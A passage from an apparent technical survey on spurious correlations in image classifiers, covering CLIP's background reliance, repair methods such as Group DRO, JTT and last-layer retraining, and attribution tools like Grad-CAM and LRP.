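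Later experiments suggest that the last layer also affects robustness. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured effective robustness for 89 models and found that CLIP's dropped significantly when a new last layer was fitted on ImageNet, with the image encoder unchanged. (Adversarially trained networks scored lowest, in line with the findings of Moayeri and colleagues.) *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that CLIP's robustness drops after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) on ImageNet. Overlap between CLIP's training data and the test sets can't easily explain the first result, because the encoder had seen the same pictures either way. The new last layer presumably picked up ImageNet's correlations.

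Wang and colleagues tested whether CLIP's robustness comes from its training objective. They fine-tuned CLIP on data with artificial spurious features and found that the objective gave no more robustness than standard supervised training. They reached the same conclusion in a theoretical analysis.

### Backgrounds still change the answer

In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds without training it on the dataset. They also tested CLIPpy, their modified version, which starts from different pretrained encoders and summarises an image by taking the maximum of each feature over all locations.

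| Accuracy in 2022 | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| CLIP, landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| CLIPpy, waterbirds | 76.9% | 74.9% |
| CLIPpy, landbirds | 80.0% | 84.1% |

CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds was 18.2 points lower on land than on water. CLIPpy's was only 2.0 points lower, but mostly because it did worse than CLIP on water, and its worst-group accuracy was less than five points higher than CLIP's. The comparison puts CLIPpy at a disadvantage because it had far less training data. The researchers' own baseline CLIP recognised 48.1% of waterbirds on land and 38.8% of landbirds on water.

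Newer and larger versions of CLIP don't necessarily do better on this test. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, measured a worst-group accuracy of 50.8% on Waterbirds for a larger model trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image and caption pairs. This model clearly still has the problem, but the result doesn't show that it is worse than the older one, because the set-ups differ (Ranasinghe and colleagues gave CLIP three classes to choose from).

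The same failure appears with other animals. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) asked CLIP to tell spiders from crabs, and for spiders on a beach CLIP was right only about 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to the spurious regions of images. In the examples it lists, a small CLIP model lost 26 to 75 percentage points of accuracy. Noise can disrupt a network in ways that a natural background doesn't, so these drops probably overstate the model's reliance on the background.

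### CounterAnimal and the effect of scale

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a dataset of real photographs, to test CLIP on its own weaknesses. They collected animal pictures from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, removed the unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one small CLIP model on the pictures and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The dataset covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For example, the small model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

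All 21 CLIP models tested did worse on the hard photographs. The table gives six of them, with the ratio of the two error rates added. B, L and bigG are image encoders of increasing size. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are training sets filtered for quality.

| Encoder and training data (2024) | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Hard error ÷ easy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 1.8 |
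| B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| L/14, DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.1 |

Five times as much data from the same source reduced the B/16 model's accuracy drop by less than a point. Larger encoders and better-filtered data reduced it much more, and Wang and colleagues conclude that both improve robustness. But although the larger models make fewer mistakes on every background, they still make about twice as many on the hard photographs as on the easy ones. Across all 21 models, the error rate on hard photographs is 1.5 to 2.1 times the rate on easy ones, and the most accurate models are not at the lower end of that range.

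Researchers disagree about how much of the drop comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that accuracy could fall without any reliance on the background, because one group of pictures may be harder than the other. The objection is reasonable, since a vulture in a tree differs from one in the sky in its pose as well as its background. The paper tests 18 CLIP models for reliance on spurious features using COVAR, a dataset of controlled variants that it introduces.

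Wang and colleagues also found that the change of group affected ImageNet networks less than CLIP, which suggests that the hard photographs are not simply harder for every network. But they chose the groups using CLIP's mistakes, so we should expect CLIP to look worse than networks that weren't used in the selection. The model used for the selection had the largest drop, 30.2 points, while models of the same design trained on other data dropped 22 to 24. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has weaknesses of its own, but only weak evidence that ImageNet networks are more robust overall.

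### Fine-tuning can bring the shortcut back

Users often fine-tune a pretrained model on their own images. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) examines how the amount of pretraining data affects accuracy on Waterbirds after fine-tuning. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them. A mid-sized one had a worst-group accuracy of 44.6% after pretraining on 1.3 million ImageNet images, and 89.3% after pretraining on a version with 12.8 million. For a convolutional network, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 63.5% to 75.1%. The number of images may not explain the whole gain, because the larger set also has many more categories and the images were altered differently in the two transformers' pretraining. The transformers still had high error rates when the fine-tuning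 data contained few counterexamples to the spurious correlation.

Even far more pretraining does not guarantee robustness. You et al. (2024) fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer with ERM and measured 97.6% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 57.9% on the worst group. Sagawa et al. (2019) reported almost the same figures, 97.3% and 60.0%, for an ordinary ResNet-50. On CelebA, CLIP's worst-group accuracy after fine-tuning was 23.3%. You et al. appear to have trained only CLIP's final projection, which may explain why their result is so much worse than that of Ghosal et al. If the encoder stays fixed, training on the skewed data changes only how the model weighs the features the encoder already computes, including the background.

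### Pretraining creates shortcuts of its own

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learn without captions or labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph. An attribution method showed which parts of two images made a model treat them as similar. CLIP matched two garbage trucks partly by the text of a logo in the corner, while the other two matched the trucks themselves. In pictures of fish, all three responded to the people in the photographs rather than the fish.

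The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each model's representation to distinguish 8 kinds of truck or 16 kinds of fish. For the shifted truck test, they added a logo to every picture. For the shifted fish test, they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes.

| Accuracy in 2024 | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
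| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the training methods. Text in an image often helps CLIP match the image to its caption, while the other two models can match copies of a photograph using only a person in the middle. This explanation fits the pattern, but CLIP was also trained on different images, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

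Reliance on text can matter in medicine. The researchers also trained a COVID-19 classifier on the representation of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images, and its balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall. It was right on every X-ray from one source, which contained no COVID-19 cases, but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative X-rays from the other source, a rough estimate based on only 25 images. PubMedCLIP had represented positive X-rays as similar because of written annotations on them.

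*From What to How* (2025) also found that CLIP has trouble with text in images and with ambiguous class names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. CLIP did significantly worse than linear classifiers on these cases but better than them on spurious visual cues. Larger CLIP models did better on both valid and spurious images.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Multimodal language models connect an image encoder to a language model so that users can ask about pictures. A background that often appears with an object can make the model report that object when it isn't there. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests for this by removing an object from a photograph and asking the model whether it is present. If the model still answers yes, the background is a likely reason, although imperfect editing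 can leave traces of the object.

The study also sorts images by whether an object is present and whether its usual background is present. It then trains LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B to keep their answers for objects in unusual settings and to unlearn the answer "yes" when only the usual background is there. The paper reports fewer invented objects and fewer errors from spurious cues after training, which suggests that even recent multimodal models rely on backgrounds. The evidence is not conclusive, because training a model to say "no" more often could also make it invent fewer objects, though the paper reports that overall performance held up in most tests. All three models are small compared with the leading commercial systems of 2026, which may behave differently.

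### Compression can help or hurt the worst group

Large models take a lot of compute to run, so engineers compress them. Zawish and Davy studied token pruning, which discards some of the image patches and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Their CLIP model divides each image into 256 patches, and they kept half. FastV keeps the patches that receive the most attention inside the network. Text-guided pruning keeps those most similar to a caption such as "a photo of a bird". Zawish and Davy's own method, MARS, tries to separate the object from the background, blanks out the background and then prunes.

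| Worst-group accuracy in 2026 | Uncompressed | FastV | Text-guided | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8% | 59.3% | 18.5% | 67.3% |
| UrbanCars | 22.8% | 26.2% | 20.0% | 40.3% |
| CelebA | 79.6% | 75.6% | 74.0% | 64.7% |

The UrbanCars task is to classify cars as urban or country, with the background and a nearby object as spurious features. The uncompressed model's average accuracy was only 51.2%, so it could barely do the task, and spurious features don't fully explain its low worst-group score.

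Text-guided pruning fails on Waterbirds because the background patches are more similar to the bird caption than the bird patches are, so pruning removes the bird and keeps the water. Zawish and Davy suggest that this happens because birds vary a lot in appearance while the water behind them looks much the same. On CelebA, where the spurious feature is part of the face, the face patches are more similar to the text than the background is, and removing the background does harm. MARS also did badly on several datasets without a stable link between background and class. On ImageNet-9, which tests models on images with swapped backgrounds, it cut worst-group accuracy from 87.5% to 26.3%.

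Average accuracy can hide such damage. Across eight datasets, a pruning method called PatchRank raised average accuracy from 79.9% to 80.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy by a relative 5.2%.

To predict whether masking will help, Zawish and Davy propose subtracting the object patches' mean similarity to the caption from the background patches'. A positive difference predicts that MARS will raise worst-group accuracy. The prediction was right on seven of eight datasets ($p = 0.035$), but one of the seven was a tie at 0%, and without it the result is not significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.063$). Using MARS only where the difference was positive, and FastV elsewhere, gave a mean worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, slightly below the 51.1% from using FastV everywhere.

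## How far can the failure be repaired without looking inside the network?

Ordinary training gives a worst-group accuracy of 60% to 75% on Waterbirds, depending on the settings. Several methods raise it to about 90% without examining what the network computes. They change which images the network trains on, how much each image counts, or how the last layer weights its inputs. Most work only if someone has already identified the spurious feature and labelled at least some images for it. To be useful, an interpretability tool has to beat these methods or make the labels unnecessary.

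### Balancing the groups

The simplest repair is to make every group count equally. With $n$ training images, $G$ groups and $n_g$ images in group $g$, each image in that group gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{n}{G\,n_g}$$

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each training image by a weight inversely proportional to the size of the image's group. On Waterbirds the weight is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land. Drawing each group equally often during training has the same effect on average. When Sagawa and colleagues did this, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. Reweighting loses its effect once a large network fits every training image, so they also had to tune how long to train and how strongly to penalise large network parameters.

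The alternative is to discard images until the groups are the same size. On Waterbirds, this leaves four groups of 56 images, less than 5% of the training set. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists a worst-group accuracy for this method of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA. These accuracies are high given how much data the method discards, although it starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

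### Group DRO

Fixed weights depend only on the size of a group, and a small group may be easy to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) sets the weights by the loss instead. Its aim is to minimise the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

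Training on the worst group alone would be unstable, because a different group could be the worst at every step. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight $q_g$ and change the weights gradually. In a version that updates all groups at once, each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss $L_g$ of each group on a batch of images.
2. Multiply each weight by the exponential of its group's loss, then rescale the weights so that they sum to one:

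$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

3. Adjust the network to lower the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

Suppose the four groups start with equal weights, the step size $\eta$ is 1, and the network does badly on the two minority groups.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | $e^{\text{loss}}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
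| Landbird on water | 0.9 | 0.25 | 2.46 | 0.31 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2 | 0.25 | 3.32 | 0.42 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.14 |

After one update, waterbirds on land, which made up 1.2% of the training images, have three times the weight of waterbirds on water. In practice the steps are much smaller. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use $\eta = 0.01$, which would raise the weight only from 0.25 to 0.252 in one step. They also keep the weights equal for the first two passes through the data, because Group DRO is sensitive to noisy minority images early on. Without this warm-up, performance fell by roughly 4.8%.

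Group DRO fails if the network memorises its training set. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so the exponentials that multiply the group weights are all close to one, and the weights barely change. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' networks fitted every training image, and Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, the latter the same as for ERM.

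In "Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts", increasing the penalty on large weights by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds kept the network from fitting every training image. The worst-group accuracy of ERM, which minimizes average loss, fell to 21.3%, because misclassifying the smallest group adds little to the average. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, reached 84.6% with the same penalty. It did about as well when training was stopped early instead.

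Even then, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The best correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

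### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, relies on the spurious correlation being stronger in some parts of the data than in others. The training data must come in several environments, such as hospitals or camera sites. IRM looks for features that call for the same last layer in every environment. In its practical form, for a network $f$ that outputs a score, it minimises

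$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $w$ multiplies the score. The second term is zero only if no environment would benefit from a larger or smaller score.

For example, suppose a feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of the images. Under the standard classification loss, the best weight for a classifier that uses only this feature is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If the background agrees with the label 95% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, the best weights are 2.9 and 1.4, so any single weight incurs a penalty. If the bird's shape agrees with the label 98% of the time in both environments, the best weight is 3.9 in each, and the penalty at that weight is zero.

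IRM doesn't need labels for the spurious feature, but it does need environments in which that feature's correlation with the class differs, and Waterbirds comes as a single training set. Memorisation is a problem here too, because a network with almost no loss on any training image also has almost no gradient in any environment, so IRM's penalty is close to zero whichever features the network uses.

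### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) guesses which images belong to the minority groups from the mistakes of a first network. The first network gets ordinary training, but only briefly, before it can memorise the exceptions. The training images it misclassifies form an error set $E$. A second network then trains from the start on all the images, with those in $E$ counted $\lambda$ times:

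$$\sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i$$

This works only if the error set consists largely of minority images. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive the share under a simple assumption. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of images with the usual background, and suppose the first network answers according to the background except in a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. By Bayes' rule, the minority share of the errors is

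$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority images make up 72% of the first network's errors, although they are only 5% of the training images. If the first network's predictions don't match the background in 20% of cases, that share drops to 17%, and most of the extra weight in training the second network goes to ordinary images that happened to be difficult. JTT therefore works best when the first network relies almost completely on the shortcut. The user also has to choose when to stop training the first network and how large to make $\lambda$, the weight given to its errors, normally by checking worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels.

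### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method that Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, leaves almost the whole network as ERM trained it. The user throws away the last layer and fits a new one on a small set $\hat D$ in which all groups are the same size:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat D} \ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W\phi(x)+b),\, y\big) + \lambda \|W\|_1$$

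The feature extractor $\phi$ doesn't change. The last term is the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. This matters because $\hat D$ contains few images relative to the number of features. Kirichenko and colleagues take $\hat D$ from the validation set, repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

Replacing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Fitting the new layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for ImageNet, and the only setting to tune is the strength of the regularization penalty.

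Retraining the last layer works better with images that the network has not trained on. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, list 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA for a version of DFR that reuses training images. A likely reason new images work better is that the network can memorise individual minority images during training. Its representations of those images would then already indicate the right label, so retraining would shift little weight from the background to the bird.

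### What DFR shows about the representation

DFR can work only if the representation contains the core feature. Suppose one entry of $h$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for water and −1 for land. With weights of 1 and 1.5, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Changing the weights to 1.5 and 0.1, while keeping the same representation, gives 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, and the network classifies it correctly.

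To test this more directly, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
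| 100% on the usual background | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that never saw a minority image recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data, so it had evidently learned, or kept, what it needed to tell the birds apart. The network trained on grey backgrounds (last row) had no correlation between background and label to learn, but it did about as badly on ordinary images as the network trained on the standard 95% skew. A low worst-group score can therefore come partly from backgrounds that distract the network, and not only from a learned link between background and label.

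All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so their bird features may come from pretraining rather than from the skewed data. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without pretraining, on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit as the spurious feature and a second picture as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, networks with a new last layer classified the second picture almost as accurately as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always matched the label, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer could still recover the core feature if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. The representation can thus lack the core feature when the spurious feature always matches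 the label and is much simpler than the core feature.

Izmailov and colleagues (2022) used DFR to compare the features that different training methods produce. According to Kirichenko and colleagues' summary, ERM features were highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as Group DRO on several datasets. If so, much of the benefit of Group DRO probably comes from the last layer too.

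Retraining only the last layer has limits. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined DFR on medical images and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network classify by shape. On images whose shape and texture conflict, the original network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on stylised images raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. A last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so these results fit the layer-by-layer comparison described earlier, in which late layers had lost part of the core feature.

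### How the methods compare

Garg and colleagues list most of these methods in a table that shows which group labels each one uses. The table also includes three methods not yet described here. EIIL searches for the split of the training data that most violates the IRM condition, and uses the parts as environments or groups. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC), like JTT, starts from a first network's errors, but it then trains a second network to represent images of the same class similarly even when their inferred groups differ. GEORGE infers the groups by clustering the representations of an ERM network.

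| Method (2026 table) | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 63.3% | 97.3% | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| GEORGE | none | 76.2% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| JTT | validation | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| EIIL | validation | 87.3% | 93.1% | 81.3% | 89.5% |
| CnC | validation | 88.5% | 90.9% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
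| DFR | validation | 92.1% | 96.7% | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

Yadav and colleagues list similar figures for Waterbirds, 91.6% for Group DRO and 92.3% for DFR. Their own method combines Group DRO with computer-generated backgrounds and reaches 92.5%, which is no real improvement.

The order of the top few methods means little. Garg and colleagues copied these figures from earlier papers, whose authors tuned their networks differently, and the same method can give very different results. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, quote the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, in which Group DRO reached only 78.6% on Waterbirds. Part of the remaining error also comes from wrong labels in the dataset. Three landbird species are labelled "waterbird", and when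 Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. A new method that scores 93% with the original labels may just be fitting the wrong labels better.

The repairs also lower average accuracy, by a few points on Waterbirds but by much more in one test on CheXpert, the collection of chest X-rays. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) defined the CheXpert groups by diagnosis, race and gender. ERM had an average accuracy of 90.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 22.0%. DFR raised worst-group accuracy to 72.7% but lowered the average to 78.7%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the patients the classifier will be used on and on which errors do the most harm.

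### Where ordinary training does as well

On other datasets, these methods often fail to beat ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared ERM with methods designed for images from sources absent from the training data, including IRM and Group DRO. ERM matched the best of them across seven datasets when it was tuned as carefully. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since it can look better just because its inventors tuned it on the shifted data.

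Their test differs from Waterbirds, where every group appears in training. Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets that covered more kinds of shift. The specialized methods helped when the data contained a spurious correlation or classes of unequal size, but they gave no consistent gain over ERM when an attribute was rare or missing from training.

Correcting for a known spurious correlation doesn't always improve a classifier. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. Garg and colleagues measured how well each method ranked malignant lesions above benign ones when no patch was present. On this scale 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 0.922, Group DRO 0.923, DFR 0.922 and JTT 0.862. The differences between the first three are smaller than the variation between runs. Presumably the network either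 relied little on the patches or had already learned to distinguish the lesions about as well as it could.

Methods that do well on Waterbirds can do worse than ERM on MetaShift, where the background is again the spurious feature. In Park and colleagues' MetaShift results, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 82.6%, while two recent methods, PDE and ElRep, had 78.1% and 72.1%. PDE and ElRep had scored 90.3% and 88.8% on Waterbirds.

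### How much depends on group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, or 162,770 labels on CelebA. JTT, EIIL and CnC train without group labels but use them on the validation set to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods do this, and argue that those validation labels should be used for training, as in DFR. In the table above, DFR beats JTT by more than five points on both datasets, with both methods using group labels for the same images.

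Recent methods do without group labels altogether. Garg and colleagues' neural classification tree (NCT) sorts the training images of each class into an "easy" and a "hard" branch, according to whether the network classified them correctly. It then trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. (ExMap, which infers groups from heatmaps, has 92.5% and 84.4% in the same comparison.)

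Ye and colleagues' Evidential Alignment reached 92.2% and 84.4%. It first trains the last layer to estimate its own uncertainty, then retrains that layer on half of the validation set, drawing the classes equally often. A correctly classified image counts once, and a misclassified one counts in proportion to the uncertainty

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k(x) + 1)}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $e_k(x) \ge 0$ is the evidence for class $k$. To choose settings, Ye and colleagues use the accuracy on the worst class, which requires only the ordinary labels. Yang and colleagues had found this criterion surprisingly effective.

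The Waterbirds result is less impressive than it looks, because the validation set already has half of each bird type on each background, and building such a set requires knowing about the background. Drawing the two classes equally often from this set gives, on average, the balanced groups that DFR needs. The uncertainty weights can hardly be emphasising the minority images, since $u(x)$ is never more than 1 and a misclassified image therefore never counts more than a correct one. The balanced validation set also explains why worst-class accuracy is a good guide there. A classifier that uses only the background gets 50% of each class right on those images, but would get 95% of each class right on images with the training proportions.

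The CelebA results are better evidence, because nobody rebalanced its photographs by gender. NCT raises worst-group accuracy from 40.3% with ERM to 86.1%, and Evidential Alignment raises it from 47.2% to 84.4%. Both come within five points of Group DRO.

Inferring groups from errors may work less well on other data. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether measures of difficulty rank minority images above the rest. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is close to the minority share of the data when the ranking is random. Ranking images by how often the network misclassified them after previously getting them right scored 23.9% on Waterbirds, against 4.7% for a random ranking, but 35.9% against 30.4% on MetaShift. Two other measures, based on the network's error and uncertainty,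 were substantially better than chance on all five datasets shown. Measures based on distances between representations were close to chance on the more realistic datasets, which may be why GEORGE does so much worse than the methods that use errors.

### Changes within a minority group

Group labels protect against a change in how common the groups are, but not necessarily against a change in the pictures within a group. A group with few training images may include only some of the kinds of pictures the classifier will meet. Jo and colleagues tested this on CelebA by making sure that the blond men in the training set wore no glasses and those in the test set all did. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the standard split to 59.8% for Group DRO, and from 80.7% to 50.3% for DFR with reused training images.

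Jo and colleagues extended Group DRO by shifting each image's representation slightly in the direction that raises the loss and training the network to classify the shifted version correctly. The maximum shift is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$, so it is largest for the smallest groups. The method raised worst-group accuracy on the men with glasses to 72.1%, still 18 points below its result on the standard split.

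## How can interpretability tools show which features a classifier relies on?

Most fixes that work on Waterbirds require someone to identify the spurious feature first. Interpretability tools might help with that. An attribution map shows which parts of one image contributed to the classifier's prediction. A concept activation vector measures whether a concept the user has named, such as water, affects the classifier's score. Other tools search thousands of heatmaps or neurons for patterns that nobody has named, and a person then judges which of them are spurious.

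### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The earliest attribution maps use the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel's value changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel. Bright spots on the map mark pixels where a small change would affect the score a lot.

A gradient map shows where changing an image would change a network's score most, but the score may not have come from those places. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed gradient maps for a network that plays the video game Breakout, in which a paddle returns a ball. The maps were brightest around the ball, not on it. They marked the positions where the ball would have to be to change the network's output most.

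*Grad-CAM* (2016) applies gradients to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer outputs a set of feature maps $A^k$, each of which is a coarse grid that records how strongly one feature is present at each location. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

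Here $s_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. Suppose a beak feature has the value 3 over the bird and 0 over the lake, a ripple feature has 0 and 4, and their weights $\alpha_k$ are 0.5 and 0.6. The heatmap is then 1.5 over the bird and 2.4 over the lake. In a ResNet, $\alpha_k$ is the last layer's weight for feature $k$ divided by $Z$, so the map shows where in the image the weighted sum $Wh$ comes from. The map is coarse because a standard ResNet-50 has a 7 by 7 grid, in which a bird's legs and the water around them easily fall into the same cell.

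### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the pixels. It starts with the whole score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron hands its share, called relevance, to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and connects to neuron $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the rule is

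$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The fractions for each neuron $j$ sum to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to the output.

Take a network with two inputs, bird = 1 and water = 2, and two hidden neurons. Neuron A computes 2 × bird + 1 × water = 4, and neuron B computes 1 × bird + 2 × water = 5. The output is A + 2B = 14. In the backward pass, 4 of the 14 points go to A and 10 go to B. Half of A's input came from the bird, so A's 4 points split into 2 for the bird and 2 for the water. One fifth of B's input came from the bird, so B's 10 points split into 2 for the bird and 8 for the water.

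| Input | Value | Gradient | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Water | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Judged by their gradients, the two inputs matter about equally, but water supplied 10 of the 14 points. In this example, each input's relevance is exactly its value times its gradient. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that the basic rule gives approximately this product in any feedforward network of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their summed input is negative.

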